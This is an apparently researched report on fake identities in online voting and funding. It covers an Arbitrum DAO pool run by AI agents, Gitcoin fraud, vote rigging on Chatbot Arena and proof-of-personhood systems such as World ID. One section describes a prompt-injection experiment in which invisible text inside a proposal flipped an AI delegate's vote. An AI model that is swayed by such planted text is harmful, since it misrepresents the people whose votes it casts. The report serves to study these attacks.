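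Event Horizon, the team that ran the pool, promised two safeguards. Pool members would need a minimum score from Gitcoin Passport, which adds up evidence that an account belongs to a real person. Any three members of a five-person committee could also change the pool's vote to an abstention. The team called a rogue vote "virtually impossible" because other delegates held far more tokens.

Some delegates were less sure. In the debate over *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, 404 DAO asked for a firm commitment to Passport, and cp0x objected that the team would be able to decide who joined its electorate. The team answered that it "cannot control who mints or votes" (minting creates a pass).

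The DAO approved the loan in September 2024. Event Horizon had estimated that it could attract more than 2,600 voters, but its mid-term report, *The mission*, gives an average of 10 to 15 per proposal for the first six months. A critic in the forum thread *Event Horizon Updates* counted 16 voters and noted that many were already delegates.

Then someone voted in the pool under several identities. Event Horizon suspected that a delegate did it to troll, and later blamed a Passport requirement that was too low. It didn't say in its posts which vote was affected or how many accounts were forged. About 30 voters took part, at least double the usual number, so half or more may have been fake. A contentious proposal could also have drawn more real voters.

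The team had just launched AI agents, and it responded by routing all voting through them. A member tells her agent what she cares about, and the agent reads each proposal and votes. She can still order it to vote a particular way. Event Horizon also announced new defences:

- It would block known VPN addresses, which hide a user's location, and look for clusters of agents run from the same internet address.
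- It would read members' conversations with their agents and look for similar instructions.
- It would freeze suspicious groups of agents, whose owners could appeal on the forum.
- It would give the committee 22 hours to veto a result after the pool's vote closed.

These powers largely support cp0x's objection, because the team could now decide whose agents voted. Event Horizon accepted that this made the pool more centralised, but argued that nobody had paid for the votes or was entitled to them.

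### The DAO takes most of the tokens back

The DAO had never approved a pool of agents. In May 2025 L2BEAT's *Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* offered three options: leave the pool as it was, cut it to 100,000 tokens, or close it. L2BEAT, a delegate that had voted for the original plan, thought the agents were worth trying, but only with too few tokens to swing a vote. Event Horizon supported the proposal.

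Most delegates who explained their votes objected to the change of purpose, not to the risk of forgery. But the delegate SEEDGov asked who controlled the 187 active agents, given that barely 18 people had voted in December. Entropy, a group that had followed the pool closely, found low participation and weak protection against Sybil attacks, but abstained because removing 7 million active votes would make it harder for an upcoming proposal to reach the required turnout.

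L2BEAT's ballot closed on June 5, 2025.

| Option | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the pool to 100,000 tokens | 139.1 million | 69.8% |
| Close the pool | 15.8 million | 7.9% |
| Leave the pool as it was | 1.0 million | 0.5% |
| Abstain | 43.5 million | 21.8% |

Inside the pool, 189 of 218 votes also favoured the cut. Those votes may reflect what the members wanted, but their agents also read the forum, where Event Horizon had endorsed the proposal. The group holding the tokens then began returning 6.9 million of them to the treasury, according to an update in the forum thread.

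The pool stayed busy for another six months. Event Horizon's *AGV* ballot (2025), on candidates for a council, had drawn 385 votes by December 3. In February 2026, the pool's ballot on *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* drew one vote. In March, *Automate the Consolidation of Idle Funds* drew two, and in April, *Transfer 6,000 ETH and Idle Stablecoins* drew none. Votes fell from 385 to one in about two months, which looks more like a platform switching off its agents than hundreds of people separately losing interest, but that is a guess.

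*Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* dates the end to about September 2025, when the one-year loan expired and the DAO did not renew it. It does not mention the June vote, which had already taken back 98.6% of the tokens.

### Do more agents make a pool harder to capture?

Event Horizon's main argument for agents was that governance takes too much time. A conscientious voter has to read long forum threads, join calls and vote twice on each proposal. The team argued that 1,000 agents, each 95% faithful to its owner, would represent the community better than ten people voting for themselves.

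Agents voting on behalf of members can reflect a community's views better than a small turnout does. Suppose 60% of a community favours a proposal. Ten randomly chosen members would reject it 17% of the time and tie 20% of the time, while 1,000 agents that match their owners' views 95% of the time would almost always approve it if their errors were random. But the errors may not be random if the agents share a model. If 52% of owners favour a proposal and the 5% of agents that err all turn a yes into a no, only 47% of the agents vote for it and it fails. The 95% accuracy is also an assumption. Qi and colleagues measured about 85% when models predicted people's presidential votes.

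The team also claimed that every new agent makes the pool harder to capture, because a forger then has more agents to outvote. The table tests this claim for a forger whose side is losing 60 to 40 among the real members. It uses Event Horizon's estimate that setting up an agent takes under two minutes.

| Real members voting | Votes against and for the forger's side | Forged agents needed | Time to set them up |
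|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 to 6 | 4 | 8 minutes |
| 150 | 90 to 60 | 31 | About 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 600 to 400 | 201 | Under 7 hours |

The claim is true, but the protection grows only in proportion to the number of real members, and a program could do the forger's seven hours of work. Agents also keep voting until somebody stops them, so a forger who once had to cast every fake vote by hand can now set up each agent once and use it in every later ballot.

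The claim also assumes that the new agents belong to different people. If one person had controlled 94 of the 187 agents that SEEDGov asked about, they would already have had a majority. An outside observer would see the number of agents grow quickly whether the pool was popular or captured.

Address tracking and chat review make forgery more work, but probably not much more. A forger can spread his agents over many ordinary internet connections, and a language model can write 200 differently worded sets of preferences that all lead to the same vote. Honest members who want the same thing may look more suspicious than his agents do. Event Horizon admitted that it could not be certain each agent had its own human, and offered to abstain whenever the pool was likely to decide a contentious vote. Abstaining in those cases would remove most of the reward for capturing the pool, but it would also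 defeat most of the pool's purpose.

### Changing the text instead of the voters

An attacker may be able to sway an AI voter without forging accounts. In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, a political scientist describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 his views on corporate governance and asking it about a shareholder proposal at Microsoft. Claude recommended voting no, as he would have done. He then added text to the proposal, in characters invisible to people, falsely claiming that large investors supported it, and Claude switched to yes. He reports that recent models often notice such messages but are sometimes still fooled, though he gives no success rate.

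He also built an agent that followed the principles of ISS, a firm that advises shareholders how to vote. Its recommendations matched those of ISS on more than 90% of 35 real proposals, and it was harder to sway than an agent without those principles. But he still reversed one of its recommendations, on a Disney proposal, by adding a visible section that claimed major asset managers had publicly backed the idea.

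A single piece of text can change the vote of every agent that reads it, whereas a forged account adds only one vote. Event Horizon's agents considered forum discussions, so anyone with one forum account could have put text in front of all of them, and no identity check would prevent this. The *DAO-AI* simulations of past votes are little help in assessing this risk, because the people who wrote the proposals were presumably trying to persuade human voters.

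The danger is greater if the agents reason alike. The reasons Event Horizon published for its votes offer slight evidence that they do. On a plan for community support groups, its summary gives one rationale for 78 supporting votes and another for 12 opposing ones. But the summary was meant to group similar reasons, so the agents' own explanations may have varied more.

### Gitcoin's fake donors

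Gitcoin has fought forged identities for longer than Event Horizon did, and with money directly at stake. At first, transaction fees protected its matching pool. Gitcoin's *A Community Based Roadmap for Sybil Detection Across Web 3* (2022) gives the example of a donor who splits $16 among 16 accounts and receives a $240 subsidy if the pool pays in full. The fees below are invented for illustration.

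- At $20 per donation, the forger pays $320 in fees and loses $80.
- At 10 cents per donation, he pays $1.60 and gains more than $238.

In its seventh round Gitcoin added a cheaper network for donations, and fees fell sharply. It concluded that it now had to raise "the price of identity" instead. Over the next few rounds it built a system with three parts:

1. Donors who verified themselves with outside identity services received a "trust bonus", which gave their donations more weight in the subsidy formula.
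2. A program trained on earlier cases flagged accounts that behaved like forgeries.
3. Human reviewers examined flagged accounts. If a reviewer judged an account fake, its donations no longer drew a subsidy. Gitcoin did not punish accounts that only the program had flagged.

By the ninth round, the program was flagging more accounts than the reviewers could examine. Gitcoin chose to let some forgers through instead of punishing honest donors, and covered the cost with what it called a "fraud tax". No project received less than it expected as a result, but forgery was still profitable. The programme's stewards voted to end the tax in the eleventh round, in September 2021.

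The roadmap reports that the tax fell from round to round but does not give the share of donors who were fake. Gitcoin checked its count by having reviewers judge a random sample of accounts and analysts compare the results with the number the program had flagged. The roadmap leaves out collusion because Gitcoin could not define it clearly for donors from so many cultures.

The roadmap also proposed a portable identity score, which became Passport. Gitcoin's *Sybil Resistance in Quadratic Funding* (2024) describes how donors collect "stamps" for things such as social media accounts, past blockchain transactions, bank connections and identity documents. Each stamp adds to a score, which determines whether a donation qualifies for matching and how much weight it gets.

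A score lets each organiser choose how strict to be. Event Horizon set its requirement too low and let a forger in, but a high requirement would shut out honest people who have few online accounts or do not want to hand over documents.

Gitcoin credits Passport with cutting the number of flagged addresses by about 60% in one set of rounds, but gives neither the original number nor the method. The drop could mean that there were fewer forgers, that forgers had learned to collect the right stamps, or that Gitcoin's new scoring model flagged different accounts.

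### A few hundred votes on Chatbot Arena

Researchers can measure what an attack requires more precisely on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, because they can replay its past votes. The site ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these choices into scores, and a model gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

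Hiding the models' names is supposed to prevent favouritism, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that simple word-counting programs could identify the model behind a reply with very high accuracy. The researchers reported this to the site's team in August 2024, and the team gave them a simulator to estimate how many votes an attack would need.

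An attacker can enter prompts until the model he favours appears and then vote for it. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) tested this on three models. When 10% of the votes were fraudulent, each model moved more than four places in the ranking.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) describes a method that takes much less effort, tested on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. If the site drew pairs evenly, a given model would appear in 2 of every 129 comparisons, so an attacker who voted only when it appeared would need about 19,000 prompts to cast 300 votes. But a model also rises when its closest rivals lose, so the attacker can use comparisons that don't include it. With this method, a few hundred new votes, or about 0.02% of the total, were enough to improve a model's rank.

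The gap between 10% and 0.02% partly reflects differences in the attacks and how they were measured. The 10% attack moved models by several places and used only votes for the favoured model, whereas the 0.02% attack chose each vote for its effect on the rankings and counted smaller improvements. Rankings can also be fragile without an attacker. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing 0.003% of the votes could change the order at the top.

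More votes make a ranking harder to manipulate, but only to a degree, as with Event Horizon's agents. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied a set of about 100,000 votes, similar in size to LMArena's rankings for code and search. The paper predicts that manipulating the text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, would take more fraudulent votes, but it found "no exponential advantage" to size. Working out the best prompt language for an attack, or the best rival to nominate for inclusion, took less than five minutes on one processor for all 55 models.

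Proposed defences include requiring users to log in, limiting how often they can vote and detecting malicious votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking* tested several defences and concluded that the site needs stronger ones. A limit on votes per account works only if accounts are hard to get. If each account could vote five times a day, 60 accounts could still cast 300 votes daily.

Malicious votes are also hard to detect when they are sincere. An attacker who knows that his model is unusually good in Korean can write all his prompts in Korean and honestly pick the better reply. Together, these votes make the model look better than it is for people who use other languages.

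These studies used simulations and old records to avoid disturbing the live ranking. They measure how easily someone could rig the ranking but don't show how often anyone has done so.

### The fakes that nobody catches

The rate of forgery in a live system is harder to measure than the cost, because investigators can count only the accounts they recognise as fake. Suppose reviewers judge 7.8% of a random sample of donors to be fake, wrongly including 2% of the honest donors.

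- If they catch 60% of forgeries, the true share is 10%.
- If they catch only 20%, the true share is 32%.

The sample cannot show which of these is right. According to Gitcoin's roadmap, nobody knows for certain whether a flagged account is part of an attack or only looks like it. Reviewers' judgements also train the program, so a type of forgery that fools the reviewers can enter the training data labelled as an honest donor.

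Better forgeries could make forged accounts appear less common even as their number grows. In one Gitcoin round, a reviewer who read Chinese noticed that the Chinese text on an account's profile was gibberish, which other reviewers might have missed. A language model would have written a fluent profile. If reviewers caught only 20% of forgeries because of such models, down from 60%, the true share of forged accounts could double from 10% to 20% while the measured share fell from 7.8% to 5.6%.

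The cases that become public are also likely to be the clumsy ones. Event Horizon's forger was probably a troll, and turnout jumped. Someone who added two accounts to a pool of 15 voters could have decided a close ballot unnoticed.

Organisers could estimate what share of fake accounts their reviewers catch by planting some of their own and counting how many are found. The estimate would apply only to fakes of the same quality, so organisers would have to repeat the test whenever attackers got better models.

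## How proof of personhood works, and how it extends to AI agents

A patient forger can collect enough stamps to give several accounts a good Gitcoin Passport score. Proof of personhood aims for a stronger guarantee that each person can take part only once in a given vote or funding round, without revealing anyone's identity to the organisers.

### One voter in two polls

Checking passports would stop people from voting twice, but it would also let the organisers record how each person voted. *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (Buterin, 2025) describes the usual solution, which relies on a hash function, H, and zero-knowledge proofs. The hash function turns any input into a short code that nobody can use to recover the input. Zero-knowledge proofs show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

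1. Enrolment: a person shows an issuer something that is hard to have twice, such as an iris or a passport.
2. Uniqueness check: the issuer compares it with all earlier enrolments and turns away anyone already on file.
3. Credential: the person's phone picks a secret number, s, and the issuer adds the hash H(s) to a public list.
4. Proof: to use a service, the phone computes H(s, name of the service). It then proves that this code comes from the same s as some entry on the list, without showing which entry.
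5. Nullifier: the service stores the code and rejects it if it ever arrives again.

Suppose Nora votes in a poll about a park and later in one about a library.

- For the park poll, her phone computes H(s, "park"), which comes out as 7f3a. It sends this code with the proof and her vote. The code is new, so the vote counts.
- If she tries again from another account, the phone can only produce 7f3a, and the poll rejects the ballot.
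- For the library poll, H(s, "library") comes out as c215. That code is new too, so she can vote.
- Someone who sees all the ballots in both polls cannot tell that 7f3a and c215 belong to the same person, or which entry on the public list is hers.

WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol*, a copy of the white paper of the identity project World, describes attaching a vote to the proof in this way.

Anyone who learns s can compute Nora's code for every poll and look up her votes, so she must keep it secret. The organisers must also give the two polls different names. Otherwise her phone produces the same code twice, which either blocks her second vote or links it to her first.

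The cryptography guarantees one code per entry on the list. Whether each person has only one entry depends on the enrolment.

### What makes a second identity costly

The main methods of enrolment differ in what a forger would need in order to enrol twice. Many entries in the last three columns are inferences from how each method works.

| Method | What a second identity takes | Who must be honest | Who is left out | Strength against current AI |
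|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris scan | Another person's eyes or a convincing fake | The scanner's maker and whoever compares the scans | People with damaged eyes or no scanner nearby | Strong |
| Government document | A second citizenship or a corrupt official | Every state whose documents count | People without official documents | Strong for digital signatures, weak for photographs |
| Social graph | Friendships with real people | The accounts where trust starts, and most people who vouch | People with few contacts in the network | Declining |
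| Simultaneous gathering | Being in two places at once | The organisers at every site | People who can't travel or are busy at that hour | Strong |
| Timed online puzzles | Solving two sets of puzzles in the same few minutes | Whoever supplies the puzzles | People who are offline at that hour or can't see the puzzles | Weak |

Iris recognition has the best-measured error rates. For the other methods there seem to be no comparable figures.

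### Iris scans and false matches

World, formerly Worldcoin, is the largest project to use irises and was co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Its scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*) and turns the iris pattern into a code. According to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*, a server then has to compare that code with the codes of everyone who enrolled earlier. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* reported that World had verified nearly 18 million people by March 2026.

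With so many comparisons, even a tiny error rate matters. Suppose the codes of two different people match by mistake once in a billion comparisons.

- A newcomer faces 18 million comparisons, so the expected number of false matches is 18 million / 1 billion = 0.018.
- The server would therefore turn away about 1.8% of honest newcomers, or one in 56, as duplicates.
- With a billion codes on file, the expected number would be 1, and the server would turn away 63% of newcomers.

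The best iris systems do much better than this invented rate. Daugman's *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons* compared 632,500 images from a border-crossing programme with one another. At reasonable thresholds, fewer than 1 in 200 billion comparisons gave a false match. At a rate of 1 in 200 billion, World would turn away about one in 11,000 honest newcomers today, and one in 200 if it had a billion people on file.

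A stricter threshold reduces false matches but lets more people enrol twice, because two photographs of the same eye are never identical. In a 2013 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, some programs searched records of 1.6 million people and missed the right person less than 1.5% of the time, or about half as often when they used both eyes. At a miss rate of 0.75%, if 1,000 enrolled people tried to get a second identity, seven or eight would succeed. A forger would therefore gain few identities this way, unless people can learn to spoil a scan on purpose. None of these figures come from World's own system.

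World's system seems to depend on an honest comparison server as well as the Orb, because a dishonest server could let duplicates through. World's white paper, however, calls the Orb the only trusted component. The Orb has to recognise fakes, and WorldDAO's *World ID implementing PoP at scale* says the rate of false acceptance depends largely on how well it does so. AI software is of little use for fooling the Orb because it cannot supply a new living eye.

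Access is a bigger limitation. World opened its app to people in more than 150 countries in October 2026, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* reports that eye disorders can make recognition less accurate.

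### Government documents

Proof of personhood can build on passports, because governments have already done most of the enrolment. A phone can read a passport's chip and prove in zero knowledge that the passport is valid. However, *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 850 million people have no official identification. People with two citizenships can enrol twice, and Buterin warns that a hostile government could create millions of identities to swing an online vote.

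AI helps someone fool an identity check only if the check relies on appearances, because AI tools can't forge a state's cryptographic signature. Adler and colleagues note that these tools can already produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a driving licence.

The European Union is building the largest system of this kind. Every member state must offer a free digital identity wallet by December 2026, and the identification data in it must be unique within that country. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) finds that these wallets cannot yet give each person exactly one anonymous identity per website. The zero-knowledge proofs specified for the wallets take less than a second on a phone, but they still disclose at least one personal attribute, and the EU's reference app leaves them switched off. A wallet owner can also have several pseudonyms at the same service and delete them, so one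 person could return as an apparently new user.

### Friends, gatherings and puzzles

SybilGuard and SybilRank look for fake accounts in a network of friendships. Trust starts at accounts known to be honest and spreads from friend to friend for a few steps. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* explains that these methods assume real people are well connected to one another and have few friendships with fake accounts.

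Suppose 1,000 real people each have ten real friends. An operator creates 10,000 fake identities, and 20 of the real people each accept one as a friend.

- When trust has spread evenly among the real people, about 20 in every 10,020 of their links lead to a fake. About 0.2% of the trust leaks out per step, or 2% in ten steps.
- The fakes share that 2%, so the average fake has about 1/500 as much trust as the average real person.
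- If all 1,000 real people accept a fake friend, one link in 11 leads to a fake, and up to 61% of the trust can leak out in ten steps.

How many real people the fake accounts befriend matters far more than how many fakes there are. A language model that can keep up thousands of conversations for months makes those friendships much easier to form. Schoenebeck and colleagues found that an attack can also defeat these methods at the edge of the network. Real people there may have few connections too, so they are hard to tell from fakes.

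BrightID, which dates from 2018, and Circles use friendships to establish identity. Buterin thinks the main problem for such projects is growing to a very large number of users.

Some proofs of personhood use physical gatherings, because nobody can be in two places at once. *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (Ford, 2026) describes "pseudonym parties", which Ford first proposed in 2008. People enter a lobby before a deadline, the doors close, and each person receives one token on the way out. Many towns can hold parties, but they must hold them at the same time, as in Douceur's proofs, or one person could attend several. Encointer has run such meetings in Zurich. An AI agent can't attend in person, so the main risk is a corrupt organiser who hands out extra tokens.

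Idena moved the idea online. Its members all had to solve picture puzzles within the same two minutes. Ford reports that the puzzles appeared to keep out automated abuse between 2019 and 2022, although operators found they could pay real people to solve them. Relying on such puzzles now would be unwise. Porcelli cites one program that passes every challenge in a widely used CAPTCHA system with no more attempts than a person needs, and another that beats people on most visual-reasoning benchmarks. Agents still fail some newer tests, which also examine how a user moves through a realistic interface, but programs that adapt catch up within months.

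### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues define a personhood credential by two requirements, without choosing between these methods. First, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, with an expiry date or regular checks to limit theft and resale. Second, the holder has a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can connect those pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer pool their records.

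The limit applies to each issuer separately, so a person could hold one credential from her government, another from World and a third from a local association. Adler and colleagues want several issuers because a single one would have too much power and leave people no choice about what to hand over. On a social network, a forger with five credentials does little harm compared with one who has 5,000 accounts.

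Voting is less forgiving. Suppose 100 people vote in a poll that accepts credentials from five issuers.

- Ninety people use one credential each, and ten people use all five. The poll receives 140 ballots.
- Forty of the ballots, or 29%, come from extra identities. The poll cannot spot them, because credentials from different issuers produce unrelated codes.
- If 13 people used all five, the share would be 34%. That is above the one-third limit at which the supermajority rule of Shahaf and colleagues stops working.

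A poll can avoid this by accepting only one issuer, but then it shuts out everyone who cannot or will not enrol there.

More than two years later, Porcelli still describes personhood credentials as a framework that no one has deployed. World ID is probably the nearest working equivalent. Other projects prove less. PACT, a plan for anonymous credentials in web browsers, shows that the user has an account, a subscription or a phone number, any of which an attacker can buy for the same price as anyone else. The EU's age-verification system proves only that someone is old enough.

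Porcelli proposes building on the EU wallets. An issuer would check a person's wallet once per period and sign a fixed number of tokens without seeing them, so it could not recognise them later. Websites would accept the tokens as proof that a person vouches for the visitor. Most of the parts exist, but the limit would apply to each pseudonym, so a person could get more tokens by creating new pseudonyms until the wallets prevented this.

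### Privacy, coercion and central control

Most privacy objections to World concern the iris data. Privacy Guides' *Sam Altman wants your eyeball* (2025) argues that even if World keeps no photographs, it processes and stores a code derived from them, which a thief could steal. World says, in a statement quoted by Forrester, that the Orb sends the encrypted data to the user's phone and then deletes it. Several parties jointly compare the encrypted iris codes, and none has access to the underlying data. This protects well against a thief who breaks into one party's computers, but less well if the parties collude. The theft of an iris code is also harder to recover from than the theft of a password, because the victim can't change their iris.

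Several regulators have objected that World paid people to enrol, and encryption does not address this objection. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court ordered the deletion of biometric data in 2025 because World had obtained consent by offering its cryptocurrency. The Philippines' privacy commission ordered World to stop for a similar reason. Hong Kong's commissioner had already called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

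Buterin's objections would apply even if no data ever leaked. Many people keep a public account and a private one on the same site, and an average person can fairly easily get about five Google accounts. If a site allows only one account per person, each user has to do everything there under one name. A government or an employer could also force a user to reveal her secret s, which would expose her accounts everywhere. Each code could instead be computed jointly with the service, which makes coercion harder because she can't prove which account is hers without the service's help. But the service then has to stay online and take part, which a simple program on a blockchain cannot do.

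Adler and colleagues acknowledge that an issuer could give itself fraudulent credentials, and that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. They suggest audits, published source code and competition among issuers. Outsiders would find it hard to detect fraud by an issuer, because the privacy that protects Nora would also hide 10,000 invented voters. They might notice only if the public list had more entries than there were people who could have enrolled. Adler and Hitzig both worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive co-founded World, but their proposal does not endorse any particular system.

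### Several identities at a rising price

Buterin proposes dropping the rule of one identity per person. He thinks even a fixed limit of five is risky, because someone who knows the limit can demand to see all five. He disagrees with Adler and colleagues, who want each person to have a small, bounded number of identities.

Buterin also rejects selling identities at a flat price, because that would favour the rich twice over. A voter with ten times the resources of another can buy ten times as many votes, and if her stake in the outcome is also ten times as large, each vote is worth ten times as much to her. Her votes are then worth 100 times as much in total. He concludes that if N identities bring N² times the benefit of one, they should also cost N² times as much.

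- If the first identity costs $1, someone who wants five for privacy pays $25.
- An operator who wants 1,000 pays $1 million instead of $1,000.

In quadratic funding, the profit from forgery depends heavily on the starting price of an identity. If a forger splits a $100 gift to his own project among 50 identities, he draws a $4,900 subsidy from a matching pool that pays in full. At $50 each, the identities would cost him $2,500, leaving a profit of $2,400.

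Nobody sets such a price in practice, but Buterin expects it to arise where many kinds of identity exist side by side, including passports, iris scans, social media accounts and vouching by friends. Most people have a few of these, and each additional one takes more effort to get. Someone with damaged eyes can use a passport, and a stateless person can have friends vouch for them. This stops working if one kind becomes so common that services can demand it from everyone.

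He doesn't measure how fast the cost rises. Adler and colleagues think email addresses and phone numbers are too easy to collect in bulk, and agents make collecting them even easier. Plural identity therefore looks better suited to social media, where a few extra accounts do little harm, than to a vote that a few ballots could decide.

### Lending a World ID to an agent

An AI agent can't pass an iris scan, but the person it acts for can pass one and vouch for it. Adler and colleagues suggested this use in 2024. A marketplace could check that each agent acts for a real person and suspend that person if the agent cheats. It could also detect when one person controls several apparent buyers making low offers to the same seller.

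World launched a toolkit for this, AgentKit, in March 2026. Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* describes how it works for a company that rents web browsers to agents:

1. The principal verifies herself at an Orb.
2. She registers the agent's wallet in AgentBook, a program on World's blockchain that links wallets to verified people.
3. Before each session, the agent signs a message with the wallet's key. The message includes the address of the service and expires quickly, so a copy is of little use to anyone else.
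4. The service checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook.

One person can register many agents (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*). AlexaBlockchain reports that services can still count usage per person, so that all of someone's agents share one allowance.

World tested this in public in June 2026, when it expanded AgentKit to coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. According to Unchained, agents found an online shop, applied a discount and ordered hats from a batch of 500, limited to one per verified person no matter how many agents that person used. The test shows that the counting works when people have little reason to cheat, since few would rent someone's identity to get a hat. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that World included agent checks in a set of tools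 for banks in October, although Torpey notes that World named no bank as a customer.

An AgentKit signature shows that the signer holds the key to a registered wallet. It doesn't show that the principal approved a particular action, or that nobody has copied the key. If a service counts per person, its operator also learns which agents have the same principal, so a principal can't keep two activities separate there.

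Other proposals focus on responsibility. Zagarella (2026), in *Verified Human Root Attestation for Agent Delegation Chains and Audit Records*, proposes a standard record showing that a biometric check confirmed a living, identified person at the start of a chain of delegation. If that person's agent hires a second agent, the record stays attached, so an investigator can trace the second agent's actions back to that person. Companies are also starting to sell tools that tie agents to people's approval, such as the fingerprint authentication described by Burt (2026) in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*. These tools help establish who is responsible for an action, but a voting system must also detect when two approvals come from the same person.

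### Counting principals instead of agents

Suppose Ravi and Tess each run one agent and Uma runs 50. They vote on a proposal that only Uma supports.

- If every agent has a vote, the proposal passes by 50 to 2.
- If each agent must present its principal's code for this poll, all of Uma's agents present the same code. The poll counts it once, and the proposal fails by 2 to 1.

The organisers also need a rule for when Uma's agents disagree, such as counting only the last ballot. In quadratic funding, they would add up the gifts from each principal's agents before applying the formula, as group matching does for social groups.

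Reid and colleagues recommend linking agents to their principals and, to support those links, allowing each human principal at most one root credential. This limit works only as long as people keep their credentials to themselves. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same condition to every system of this kind.

Organisations do not fit this scheme because they have no iris to scan and cannot attend a pseudonym party. Yet many agents work for companies, and some of the most active voters in the Arbitrum DAO are organisations. Counting every employee's credential would let a company with 1,000 employees direct 1,000 votes, while counting each registered company once would let a person gain votes by registering more companies. The EU wallet rules include identification data for legal entities, but proving that a company exists does not prove that its owner has no others. Zagarella's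 proposal allows a group to approve an agent jointly, for example three directors out of five. This would establish responsibility for the agent, but not how many votes the company should have.

A voting system could also give organisations no ballot and let their members vote as individuals. This suits decisions about what a community wants, but works less well for a DAO if companies hold much of the treasury's tokens and can leave.

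Some agents may have no principal. The owner may have died or lost interest while the agent still has money to pay for its computing, or a program on a blockchain may control its wallet. Excluding such an agent from a vote about people's wishes deprives nobody of a say. But it may still buy, sell and rate others in a marketplace, so a reputation system needs some way to handle it.

*Toward Web 4.0* notes that no current standard allows AI voters to be counted as distinct entities, and suggests three possible bases for one: the fingerprint of the underlying model, a statement from the operator, or a deposit. But thousands of unrelated agents can share one model and therefore one fingerprint. An operator's statement is weak evidence unless someone has checked the operator, and an agent without a principal may have no operator to ask. Deposits would work for any agent, but anyone who paid 1,000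 of them would count as 1,000 participants.

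## Rented and sold identities, and ballots designed to defeat vote buying

Proof of personhood doesn't show who controls a verified account. An operator who cannot forge 100 identities may be able to pay 100 people for theirs and let AI agents run the accounts.

### Idena's paid participants

The most detailed evidence comes from Idena, the network whose members all solved puzzles at the same time. *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) covers the network from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens.

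Members had to pass the test again every one to three weeks. Idena paid them in its own token for passing and for running a node, a computer that helps maintain the blockchain. The test kept bots out, although Ohlhaver and colleagues estimate that a few unusually fast people could keep two accounts, or very rarely three.

Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of each account's earnings, and anyone with the account's private key could withdraw the locked money, which closed the account. A seller who kept a copy of the key could therefore take the buyer's payment, withdraw the money and leave the buyer with nothing. So instead of buying accounts, operators paid people to keep taking the test.

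The rewards made that profitable. The median reward was $14 per account per round, and the median wage in Indonesia was about $0.72 an hour. An operator who paid the local wage for half an hour's work would have spent 36 cents, though nobody outside the pools knows what the operators really paid.

The first sign of trouble was that many wallets sent their rewards to the same address at the same time. The money then went to an exchange and never came back to the members. There were also modified copies of Idena's software that let people take the test without seeing their account's key. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about finding more than 500 people who would take the test for pay or recruit others. Idena added watermarks to the puzzle screens to alert such people, but the pools kept growing.

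### Bringing the pools into the open

In March 2021 Idena began letting accounts join openly declared pools. A pool's operator ran one node for all its members, received their spendable rewards and could close their accounts. The pool got one vote, however many members it had.

The community hoped this would make pools visible and that members would no longer need to share their keys. It also made pools cheaper to run, because an operator with 500 accounts now needed one node instead of 500. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the share of accounts outside pools fell from 62% to 27%. The table shows the position on May 7, 2022.

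| | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts outside pools | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| Small pools (up to 15 accounts) | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Larger pools | 61% | 70% | 2% |

Ohlhaver and colleagues then examined the 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts:

1. They looked for accounts in the same pool that acted simultaneously or one straight after another, for example by all joining or all closing. This suggests that one person held the keys.
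2. They followed the money. In most pools, members had sent the operator even what they earned before joining, and the operator passed nothing back on the blockchain.
3. They treated pools that sent money to each other as a single entity.

All 31 pools showed signs that the operator had the members' keys, and grouping the pools by the transfers left 23 entities. In May 2022 these entities controlled at least 40% of accounts and the distribution of about 48% of rewards, although they made up less than 0.6% of the network's entities. Three of them controlled 19% of accounts and 24% of rewards.

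These operators had captured accounts and money, but few votes. Idena gave each pool one vote, so the 31 pools had at most 31 votes, under 1% of the total. If every account had had a vote, 23 operators would have held about 40% of the votes.

Counting a pool once resembles the discounts for coordinated donors in quadratic funding. This method worked here because operators declared their pools to save money. An operator who cared more about votes could have taken the accounts out of the pool, and each account would have gained a vote after three rounds. Ohlhaver and colleagues saw no one do this. But an operator could have kept a pool secret from the start, and its members would then appear in the table as independent voters.

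### Willing members or puppets

Puppeteering is when one party controls accounts that were each verified as belonging to a different real person. Ohlhaver and colleagues use the word more narrowly, because some people had good reasons to hand over their keys. Running a node and exchanging the rewards for local money took effort, and an operator could do both for a fee.

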